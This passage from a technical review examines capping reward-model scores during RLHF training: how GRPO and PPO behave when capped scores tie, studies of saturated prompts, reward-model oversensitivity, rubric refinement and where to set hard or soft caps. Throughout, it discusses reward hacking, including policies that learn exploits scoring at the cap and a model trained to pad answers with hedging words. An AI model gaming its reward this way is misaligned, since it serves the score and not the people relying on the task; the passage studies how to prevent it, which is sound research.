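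Fractional rewards have no such limit. That paper trained language models to recommend items and based the reward on how many people had named each item. When only one list in a group earned any reward, it got the same advantage whether it matched one person out of 40 or all 40. One run on Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, as its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained without trouble once the researchers controlled for length, so they describe the calculation as a worst case. Scores just below a reward model's cap can differ by even smaller fractions.

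A reward model's errors also matter most when the gaps between scores are small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true usefulness plus noise. When responses are about equally useful, most of the spread between their scores is noise, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges it to the same size as a real difference. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division raised the win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. It made little difference in mathematics with correct-or-incorrect rewards. None of these runs had a cap, but a cap that most responses reach would leave many groups with this kind of narrow spread.

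*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains how two popular variants of GRPO treat the spread of scores within a group differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so score differences that a cap has compressed stay small. DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is exactly zero. This avoids wasted updates when every response ties, but DAPO still keeps the group with seven responses at 5 and one at 4.9.

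### How often a whole group ties

If each response reaches the cap with probability q, independently of the others, a group of eight ties completely with probability q⁸.

| Share of responses at the cap | All eight tie | Exactly one falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 80% | 17% | 34% |
| 90% | 43% | 38% |
| 99% | 92% | 7% |

Larger groups tie less often. With 16 responses, the chance that all of them tie at the cap is 19% when 90% of samples reach it and 85% when 99% do.

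These figures assume that every prompt has the same q. Real prompts differ, which makes full ties more common for the same overall share. In an extreme case, 90% of prompts always reach the cap and 10% never do. The overall share is still 90%, but now 90% of groups tie at the cap, more than twice the figure in the table.

The last column shows that when 99% of responses reach the cap, about 96% of the groups that still produce an update contain a single response below it. Under GRPO, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 even if it missed the cap by a hundredth of a point. Late in such a run, updates mostly train the policy to avoid whatever keeps an occasional response just under the cap. These figures don't show whether training on the differences above the cap would have been better.

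### Why the policy can still change

When all the responses to a prompt tie at the cap, the reward contributes nothing to the gradient for that prompt, but the KL penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Responses below the cap then become more common, which restores the differences in reward. With exact gradients, the reward and the KL penalty balance at the target policy. At a β of 0.005, almost all of the target policy's responses reach the cap, so a group of eight would rarely contain one below it, and the penalty would act unopposed for many updates in a row.

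In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. For each group, they measured the gradient from the task reward separately from the gradient from regularization, which combined a KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. The task gradient shrank as the variance fell, while the regularization gradient stayed about the same. Some task gradient remained even near zero variance, but it carried almost no useful signal. Wang and colleagues argue that regularization then dominates and pushes the model toward generic reasoning that hardly depends on the prompt.

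To test the role of variance, researchers trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by variance. The copy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of puzzles, while those trained on the two lowest quarters solved 10.7% and 11.0%. Filtering out low-variance prompts raised the average peak success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% with PPO and from 67.5% to 71.2% with GRPO. The gain was only 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO, which does not magnify small reward differences. The removed prompts included some where every sample failed and some where every sample succeeded, so the gains don't measure how much saturation at the cap hurts training.

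Some programs subtract the KL penalty from the reward before standardizing, which can break ties between capped responses. Suppose all eight responses in a group reach a cap of 5, and their KL penalties range from 0.25 to 0.35. Their rewards then range from 4.65 to 4.75, and GRPO scales these small differences up to a standard deviation of 1. Because only the KL penalties differ, the update favors the responses that drifted least from the reference model.

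Any other term in the reward can determine the advantages in the same way. Many developers add a penalty for length or a bonus for correct formatting. If all eight responses reach the cap, a length penalty that varies by 0.05 points between them determines every advantage, and for that prompt GRPO trains the policy only to write shorter responses. Developers may have chosen a small penalty so that length would rarely outweigh quality, but after standardization the penalty's size no longer limits its influence.

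Because all prompts share the same parameters, updates on prompts that have not saturated can still change the responses to those that have. The reward penalizes these changes only if they push a response below the cap. If the policy drifts from a clear answer to an exploit and both reach the cap, the reward does not change.

In PPO, errors in the critic's predictions can also change the policy when all the rewards are equal. If every response earns 5 but the critic predicts 4.8 at one token and 5.1 at another, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.1. When the prediction depends only on the text so far, these errors average out over the possible next tokens and add only noise. But most PPO implementations also use the critic's predictions for later tokens, and errors in those can consistently favor some tokens over others. Many implementations then rescale the advantages across the whole batch,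 which enlarges the errors when the rewards tie. This is one reason to expect PPO and GRPO to respond differently to the same cap.

### Training on saturated prompts

Researchers studied saturation closely in 2026, but mostly in mathematics, where a program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. If every sampled answer gets a 1, they are all correct, whereas responses that tie at a reward model's cap have only scored at least c, and some or all may be bad. The studies are good evidence of how training stalls, but the remedies they tested may not suit a capped reward model.

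Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, showed most clearly that training stalls on problems a model already solves almost every time. They sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 training problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and selected the 2,147 problems it answered correctly 121 to 127 times. Ordinary training on those problems raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%.

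They then took one wrong answer to each problem and cut it off at a point from which the model had roughly an even chance of recovering. Training the model to continue from these partial answers raised accuracy to 44.5%, slightly more than training on the same number of new, medium-difficulty problems (44.0%). The model could still learn from its mistakes on the saturated problems, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them. The trained model also strayed somewhat more often from correct reasoning that it was given. With a capped reward model, the method could use only responses that fell below the cap. It would teach the policy to recover from flaws that the reward model penalizes, but it would never treat an exploit that reaches the cap as a mistake.

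*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on 4,300 problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers in each group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
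| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| A reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| A score for unusual approaches added | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Three imaginary zeros added to each group | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Standard GRPO still improved the larger model by three points, so even problems with eight correct answers out of eight had some training value left. The best remedy was to prompt the model to write two wrong solutions, which gave the six ordinary ones lower scores to be compared against. This would be a doubtful choice for a capped reward model, because it would raise the probability of every output at the cap, including exploits. A fluent wrong answer might also reach the cap and provide no contrast.

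When the main reward ties, training optimizes whatever still varies, so the results depend heavily on which score is added to break the tie. Of the two added scores, the reward model's score helped both models on average. The score for unusual approaches left both worse off than standard GRPO did, and it cut the larger model's result on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 32.0 to 13.4.

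Results for other remedies conflict. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated half of each group of samples by choosing uniformly among the most likely next tokens. This beat standard GRPO on the 2025 AIME by 5.3 points with Qwen3-1.7B and 15.1 points with Qwen3-4B. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their fully saturated problems, it helped the smaller model, but the larger one scored about two points lower on average than with standard GRPO.

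Adding imaginary zeros has had similarly mixed results. The zeros lower a tied group's average, so every real response gets a positive advantage. He and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which uses invented rewards only to calculate the group's mean and standard deviation. They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that 28% to 45% of groups tied under standard GRPO. Across 245 combinations of model size, difficulty and group size, the share of tied groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

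Most of the benefit came from groups whose answers were all wrong. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, adding invented rewards to those groups raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.2%. Adding them only to all-correct groups raised it to 60.8%, and adding them to both kinds raised it to 67.2%. The modest gain from all-correct groups fits the gradient formula, since giving every response the same positive advantage adds almost nothing on average when nearly all responses tie. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) gets a related effect by comparing a group partly with past rewards on similar prompts. With a capped reward model, either method would reinforce a group at the cap whether or not its responses were good.

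Skipping saturated prompts avoids this problem. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient. If all of a prompt's samples were correct in one pass through the data, the probability that they would all be correct in the next was above 0.8 for single-step tasks and above 0.9 for longer ones. Leaving such prompts out for a pass or two saved time without reducing performance. A developer could do the same with prompts whose responses all reach a cap, but would need another measure of quality to tell whether those responses were getting worse in the meantime, because the cap would not show it.

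## Whether score differences above the cap carry information

If two responses both reach the cap, training no longer favors the one with the higher raw score. This does no harm if that response is no more likely to be the better one. Some researchers think high scores are so unreliable that training should ignore the differences between them. Others argue that an improving policy soon produces mostly high-scoring responses, so these differences matter most.

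### How far high scores can be trusted

Fu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, compare responses from trained policies with responses from the reference model. They also used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between the two responses' reward model scores into a predicted probability that the policy's response is better. For policies trained on a transformed reward, the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 rose with the predicted probability up to about 0.8, then fell.

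A predicted win probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. By the same formula, a response with a 3-point lead should win 95% of comparisons. In this experiment, larger leads were associated with worse responses, so ignoring them would have removed misleading information.

However, these responses came from policies trained against the same reward model, and a policy that has learned an exploit gets high scores for bad text. A high score may still indicate good text if the policy hasn't learned an exploit. The reward model was also fairly weak, with about 70% accuracy on test pairs.

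Reward models often fail to pick the best response. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, leading models ranked about 70% of pairs correctly, but the strongest picked the best of four responses only 49% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%, so that model's choices still carried some information.

*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten programs for each of 164 coding problems and repeated this ten times. Programs with similar high or low scores had about the same average correctness each time, while results for moderate scores varied more. This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, but when the study kept only the highest-scoring program for each problem, the share of variation in average correctness that the scores explained fell from 0.89 to 0.45. Some of that drop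 is expected, because any score predicts less within a narrow range.

In that study, a high score was good evidence that a program worked, but small differences among high scores were much weaker evidence. A cap suits this case because it keeps the difference between high and low scores and discards only the differences among high ones.

### Different scores for equally good responses

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that many score differences reflect no difference in quality at all. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. Most benchmarks miss this because they assume that one response in each comparison is better. The paper therefore measures two things separately, where ε is the smallest score difference that counts:

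discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be highly oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in distinct levels, and the reward model's errors are always less than half the gap between levels. Every better response then outscores every worse one, but two equally good responses almost never get the same score. The errors depend on features of the text, so they don't average out over training as random noise would, and a policy can learn which features raise the score.

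One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The table gives scores from Skywork V1, an open reward model. The last two columns, calculated for illustration, use a cap of −10 and the grouping method described below.

| Answer | Correct? | Raw score | Cap of −10 | Group rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
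| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | −10 | 2 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | −10 | 2 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | −10 | 2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | −15.4 | 1 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | −18.8 | 1 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | −19.3 | 1 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | −21.9 | 1 |

The correct answers differ by up to 18 points, and one of them scores below a wrong answer. Training on the raw scores would teach the policy to name Djokovic instead of Farah, although both are correct.

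As a remedy, Viswanathan and colleagues sort the responses to each prompt into groups and use the group's rank as the reward. They run the reward model four times on each response with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. The spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the reward model is. They use the scores and their spreads to estimate the probability that two responses differ by less than a set number of points, Δ. They then group the responses so that this probability is above a threshold for every pair in a group. For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 points and the threshold was 80%. The group ranks in the table are based on the assumption that dropout changes the scores little.

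Grouping and capping both create ties. The cap of −10 gives Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh the same score and keeps every difference below −10, including Sock's undeserved lead over Farah. Grouping removes that lead, but it also removes Cabal's larger, correct lead over Sock. In general, grouping removes small differences anywhere in the range and keeps large ones, even at the top.

This makes grouping a poor defense against extreme scores. Suppose seven sensible responses score 5 and an exploit scores 20. A cap of 5 gives all eight the same score. Grouping with a Δ of 10 puts the exploit alone in a higher group, and GRPO then gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as without grouping. Grouping is better suited to mild preferences for style, which may never push a score above a cap.

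### Training on grouped scores

Viswanathan and colleagues tested grouping on prompts that have several correct answers. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by at most 10% of the spread for that prompt. Skywork V1's specificity was 42% with raw scores, 44% after clipping the most extreme fifth of scores, and 53% after grouping. Its discriminative ability fell slightly with grouping, from 99% to 97%. Grouping raised the specificity of another reward model, GRM, from 41% to 79%, but lowered its discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. The share of prompts on which GRM scored every correct answer above every wrong one, a stricter measure, fell from 83% to 35%.

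Next, they built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the preference data rewarded following instructions correctly, but 10% or 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Policies trained on the raw scores first improved at the task and then got worse. With 20% hedging data, the policy trained on raw scores answered a riddle by naming a casino, adding "possibly a nightclub or a bar", then calling the casino most likely. Its later answers contained even more hedging. A policy trained on grouped scores settled on a plain answer and kept its performance on the task. Clipping worked well with 10% hedging data but was "disastrous" with 20%.

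Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping may have sacrificed the main goal instead of containing the exploit. An invented example shows how a cap could do this. Suppose a correct answer adds 4 points and hedging adds 1. A wrong answer scores 0, or 1 if it hedges, while a correct one scores 4 or 5. Any cap above 1 and up to 4 removes the benefit of hedging in correct answers and still scores them above wrong ones. If hedging adds 3 points, only a cap above 3 and up to 4 does both. With a cap of 3, a wrong but hedged answer earns the maximum, so a policy that hedges gains nothing by also solving the task.

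In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO against four existing reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty and three runs of each setting. They then compared models trained on grouped scores with models trained on raw scores on three benchmarks. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and there was no significant difference in the other 14. The table shows average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the model scored 47.2% before training.

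| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Grouped, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Grouped, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The largest gains came where training on raw scores had badly damaged the model. With ArmoRM, grouping prevented most of the damage but still left the model worse than it was before training. The 33.4 for Skywork V2 counts as no significant difference only because one of the three runs collapsed, giving the results a standard deviation of 28 points. These results are stronger evidence that grouping protects against a bad reward model than that it improves results from a good one.

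Models have been found to learn faster when the reward has more variance. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance helps only when it separates better responses from worse ones. If so, a cap that removes variance among equally good responses may slow training without discarding useful information.

### The case for better distinctions at the top

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward model most needs to be accurate among the best responses. They start from the target policy under a KL penalty, in which a response's weight grows exponentially with its score. In their model, the true quality of the reference model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A flawed reward model gives out the same scores but to the wrong responses. The KL divergence is then the same whatever the flaw, and the target policy's average quality is

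∫₀¹ q(u) × e^(u/β) du / (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of a response that scores u. This is a weighted average in which high scores count far more than low ones. At a β of 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight, the top 40% gets 98%, and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

The paper calculates how different ranking errors in the reward model would affect the win rate. If the reward model reverses the order of the best responses, the win rate looks acceptable while the policy stays near the reference model but collapses as the policy moves away. If the reward model ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly, the win rate still comes close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence.

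The same model can show the downside of a cap. Suppose the reward model ranks the worse half of responses correctly, the cap is at the median score, and β is close to zero.

| Order of scores in the top half | Average quality, no cap | Average quality, cap at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reversed | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With the cap, the policy gets the average quality of the top half, however the raw scores rank the outputs within it. This improves on using raw scores only if higher scores in the top half go with lower quality, as Fu and colleagues found in their trained policies. If higher scores go with even slightly higher quality, the capped policy does worse than the uncapped one.

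*Chasing the Tail* then tests whether a better measure of top responses improves training. Its reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that the response meets. No response can score above 100%, so good responses can easily tie, much as they do at a cap. To break the ties, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two high-scoring responses and asked it to improve the rubric to distinguish between them.

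In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two responses diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and called it an emergency, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis and made several other changes, after which the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27. Only one response had mentioned imaging, a difference that could matter a great deal to a patient.

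The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The table shows results on medical prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as judge. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models.

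| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Improved with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Improved with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Improved with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Improved with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The win rates may overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. HealthBench, a more independent check, shows nearly the same pattern. In longer runs with the original rubrics, performance peaked early and then declined rapidly. The most refined rubrics, which distinguished better between responses, delayed this overoptimization until late in training but did not prevent it.

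The researchers also tested how well the rubrics ranked high-quality responses, using response pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 40% of these pairs, partly because ties counted as errors. Using four great pairs raised agreement to 49%, and using four great and diverse pairs raised it to 48%. The diverse set still gave better training results, so accuracy on high-quality responses does not fully explain those results.

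Adding great responses helped an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model much less. Adding 5,000 pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base itself raised the policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its HealthBench score barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.303. The researchers concluded that the reward model had learned superficial features that appealed to the judge. They note that other groups have trained such models successfully on up to 20 million high-quality examples. A developer with only a few thousand comparisons may therefore be unable to make a standard reward model accurate at the top of its range, and a cap may be more realistic.

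### Removing distinctions or repairing them

Both approaches assume that errors among high-scoring responses cause much of the damage. They differ mainly on whether those responses really vary in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues' theory gives quality a fixed number of levels, so responses at the top level are all equally good, and the theory leaves out any real differences among them. *Chasing the Tail* treats quality as continuous and assumes that the score depends on quality alone, which rules out score differences between equally good responses.

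To check which problem is more serious above a proposed cap, a developer can sample pairs of responses to the same prompt that both reach the cap and ask a trusted judge which is better. If the response with the higher raw score wins about half the time, the cap discards little information. If it usually loses, the cap protects the policy, and if it usually wins, the cap discards useful information. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the answer can change during training, so checking only the starting policy isn't enough.

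Removing distinctions between responses above the cap makes most sense when the responses are equally good for the user's purpose, as with the Wimbledon question, or when no available judge can tell them apart. Repairing them is worth the effort when the responses differ in ways that someone can check, as with the medical example. Repair also becomes more valuable as the policy improves, because more of the policy's responses reach the top of the range.

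Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, use saturation to decide when to retrain the rubric writer. In an earlier method that alternated between training the policy and the rubric writer on a fixed schedule, all responses in a group tied in 27% to 32% of groups for the first 800 steps, and in 44% at step 1,000. The new method pauses policy training when too many groups have high and nearly equal scores, and trains the rubric writer on responses its rubrics failed to separate. It leaves out groups whose responses are nearly identical, since even a better rubric would have no real difference to score. The new method averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule.

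This approach can also create the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues warn about. The rubric writer earns a reward for widening the gap between two responses in the direction of their old scores. If the old scores tie, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better, and the writer is rewarded for finding reasons to agree with that choice. Even so, the resulting rubrics distinguished better from worse responses more accurately on two benchmarks.

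*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes how fixed rubrics also miss good qualities that appear only during training, so it adds criteria based on comparisons of the policy's latest responses. But more criteria help only if the judge applies them properly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give credit to responses that omit the required information or action. A vague statement can then score as high as a specific one, and training can reinforce vague statements even though the rubric's criteria are correct.

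## Where the cap is set and how sharply it cuts off

A training run covers thousands of prompts, and developers usually choose a cap before they know what scores the policy will reach. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the PPO manual page for a popular open training library, shows two summaries of Reddit posts that a policy wrote during training. The summary of a post about unwanted feelings for a friend scored 3.92, and one about a family quarrel over a loud television scored 6.84. A cap of 5 would lower only the second score. But the second summary isn't necessarily better, because each prompt's scores can include a different arbitrary offset.

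### Why one cap acts unevenly

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write the offset for prompt x as C(x) in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. The offset cancels when training compares two responses to the same prompt, but not when the score r is capped with min(r, c) or passed through any other nonlinear function.

Suppose two prompts differ only in their offsets, so that ordinary responses score 4.5 on one and −2 on the other. The table uses a cap of 5 and a β of 0.5.

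| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score of an ordinary response | 4.5 | −2 |
| Room below the cap | 0.5 | 7 |
| Most that any response can gain on an ordinary one | 2.7 times | 1.2 million times |

On the first prompt, a response only slightly better than usual reaches the cap. The responses in a group soon tie at the cap, and the policy learns little more from that prompt. On the second, an exploit can outscore an ordinary response by seven points before the cap has any effect. With that lead, the exploit could become more common than ordinary responses even if the reference model writes it 100,000 times less often. The same cap is too low for the first prompt and too high for the second, although the reward model judges the responses to both in the same way.

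Shifting all the scores by one constant doesn't help, because it moves every prompt by the same amount. GRPO subtracts a separate average for each prompt, but usually after the cap has already distorted the scores. Each prompt's offset has to be removed before the cap is applied. Two sets of experiments suggest that this matters in practice. When Wang and colleagues applied their soft cap without removing the offsets, they got worse results than with raw scores. Fu and colleagues got higher win rates from curves that removed the offsets.

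### A fixed number

The simplest cap is a fixed number for the whole run. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, an open library, describes a setting that limits raw scores to between −10 and 10 by default. Hugging Face's PPO trainer lists no such setting. Its two clipping ranges apply to token probabilities and to the critic's predictions, and its option to standardize rewards is off by default.

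A cap of 10 probably guards against outliers more than against reward hacking. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on raw scores with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, the average score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. With the larger Gemma2-9B and a reward model trained by the same recipe, the average reached only about 3.1 before signs of hacking appeared. A cap of 10 would have done little in either run. At the point where hacking appeared, a cap of 4 would have lowered most scores in the first run but far fewer in the second, so a cap that suits one reward model may not suit another.

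The lower limit can matter more than the upper one. The Skywork V1 scores for the Wimbledon question ranged from −1.3 to −21.9, far below a ceiling of 10, but a floor of −10 would raise the lowest four to the same value, giving two correct answers and two wrong ones identical scores. OpenRLHF can also standardize raw scores using their running mean and standard deviation. If it does this before applying the limits, they are ten standard deviations from the mean, which almost no response would reach.

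A cap also needs a KL penalty alongside it, but Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero by default. Every policy whose responses always reach the cap then earns the maximum, and the objective doesn't favor the sensible responses that the reference model was likely to write over exploits that score just as well. Even a very small β would break these ties in favor of the reference model if training ran long enough.

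### A cap that follows the policy

Developers who don't know the right number in advance may let the run supply it. One method that Fu and colleagues tested limits each score to

clip(r, μ − s, μ + s)

where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores. If scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 3 and the floor is 1. A sudden exploit that scores 12 then earns only 3.

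But the ceiling rises with the policy's average score. Once the policy averages 3, the ceiling moves to about 4, and a response that scores 4 earns more than one that scores 3. After ten such rounds the average is 12 and the ceiling is 13. At each stage a response can earn up to one standard deviation more than average, so training keeps rewarding higher scores, and the cap never limits how far the average can rise in total.

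A running mean that covers the whole run lags behind the policy, which can leave most responses at the ceiling for a while. But the lag can't permanently stop scores from rising. Suppose the policy's scores stayed at an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The running mean and standard deviation would approach those values, so the ceiling would pass 10 and approach 11, and responses above the average would again earn more than average ones. Scores stop rising for good only when the KL penalty outweighs the gain or the policy can't find higher-scoring responses.

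This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result, but it fits Fu and colleagues' comparison, in which this clip failed to prevent reward hacking. A developer could avoid the problem by measuring the mean and standard deviation on the starting policy and then freezing them, which gives an ordinary fixed cap.

Another method from the same comparison, which held up much better, rescales each score by the lowest and highest seen so far:

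(r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it rises linearly with the raw score, so the highest-scoring response still gets the highest reward. When scores have ranged from −2 to 6, one extra point of raw score adds 1/8 to the reward. After an exploit scores 12, an extra point adds only 1/14. As the range widens, reward differences shrink while the KL penalty stays the same size, which has the same effect as raising β. The incentive to raise the raw score therefore weakens as scores reach new highs, whereas under the moving clip it stays the same.

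### A level set by reference responses

The offset disappears if the developer subtracts the score of another response to the same prompt, since

(r + C) − (r_ref + C) = r − r_ref

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response, usually one written by the frozen reference model. A hard cap on this difference, min(r − r_ref, 3), would put the ceiling at 7.5 on the first prompt in the table above and at 1 on the second, three points above the reference score in both cases. Because the reference model doesn't change during training, the ceiling doesn't rise as the policy's scores do.

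Fu and colleagues usually sampled ten reference responses per prompt, but using one gave nearly the same training curves. Wang and colleagues wanted a level that represented a good response. For harmlessness, they used the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, where a refusal is not a suitable standard, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. To avoid repeating this during training, they assumed that the scores for each prompt followed a normal distribution and trained two small predictors, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation.

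A percentile also accounts for how widely scores vary on each prompt, which subtracting one score does not. A three-point lead may be huge on a prompt whose responses all score about the same and small on one whose scores vary widely. With a hard cap at the 85th percentile, 15% of reference responses reach the cap on every prompt. By the 1/p limit derived earlier, no response can then be more than 6.7 times as likely under the target policy as under the reference model.

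Wang and colleagues say the level should represent a good response, be within the policy's reach, and fall where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. If the level is too low, training saturates early. If it is too high, their transformation has almost no effect. These conditions can conflict on hard prompts. If the starting policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the 85th percentile of its scores is probably the score of a wrong answer, and a hard cap there would stop rewarding improvement before the policy had learned to solve the problem.

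When training combines two reward models, the level can also serve as a weight. Lowering it for one reward makes that reward saturate sooner, which leaves more of the training signal to the other. When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they set the helpfulness level at the 75th percentile instead of the 85th because they thought a policy pursuing both goals was less likely to reach it too soon.

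### The score at which quality peaks

None of these methods measures the point at which higher scores stop indicating better responses. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it directly in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small and already old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which compares the wording of a reply with that of a human-written one. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics as a proxy for true quality.

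They first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and plotted quality against reward. In both cases quality rose and then fell. They called the reward at the peak the proxy point. They also fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, because the two were related. The surface's highest point differed from the two separate peaks and gave better results as a target.

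To hold the policy at these points, they used constrained reinforcement learning. The policy had to stay as close as possible to the starting model while each average reward matched its proxy point. For a given set of weights, the policy maximizes

−KL(policy ‖ starting model) + Σ ξᵢ × (average reward i − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the proxy point for reward i and ξᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. While the average reward is below θᵢ, the weight rises. If the average goes above θᵢ, the weight falls and can become negative, so training pushes the score back down. A cap, by comparison, only stops rewarding further increases.

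Over five runs, this method produced better quality than PPO with fixed weights, with the same number of trial runs for tuning. Lowering the thresholds by 10% made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner. When the thresholds were 10% higher, the policy kept optimizing the rewards after they had stopped being useful, and quality suffered.

The method needs a measure of true quality, which developers usually lack. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation by searching for the thresholds during a single run, but the search still had to query that measure, and in one example it found only a local optimum. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied constrained PPO to a reward model built from a language model. It estimated the proxy point several times against a stronger "gold" model and kept the most conservative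 estimate.

A proxy point is an average over many responses, so it doesn't translate directly into a cap. If the average reaches the proxy point and the scores are spread evenly around it, a cap at the same number would give the upper half of the responses the same score.

The two methods also treat rare exploits differently. With one reward and a fixed weight ξ, the best policy for Moskovitz and colleagues' objective is proportional to π_ref × exp(ξ × r). This is the uncapped formula with β = 1/ξ, so the constraint in effect sets the strength of the KL penalty. In the earlier example with four kinds of response, holding the average raw score at 4 produces exploits 11% of the time, compared with 0.01% under a cap of 4 with a β of 0.5. The GPT-2 experiment couldn't reveal this weakness of the constraint for METEOR, because METEOR scores cannot exceed 1.

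### Soft caps

A hard cap has a slope of 1 below the ceiling, where each extra point of raw score adds a point of reward, and a slope of 0 above it. A soft cap replaces the corner with a curve. Fu and colleagues propose the sigmoid of the lead over a reference response, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

The reward is the sigmoid of the policy response's lead, which is its score minus the reference response's score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the policy's response to the reference. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and rises most steeply at a lead of zero, which is about where the policy starts. With several reference responses, the reward is the average of the sigmoids.

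Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the same quantity, with their higher reference level:

reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

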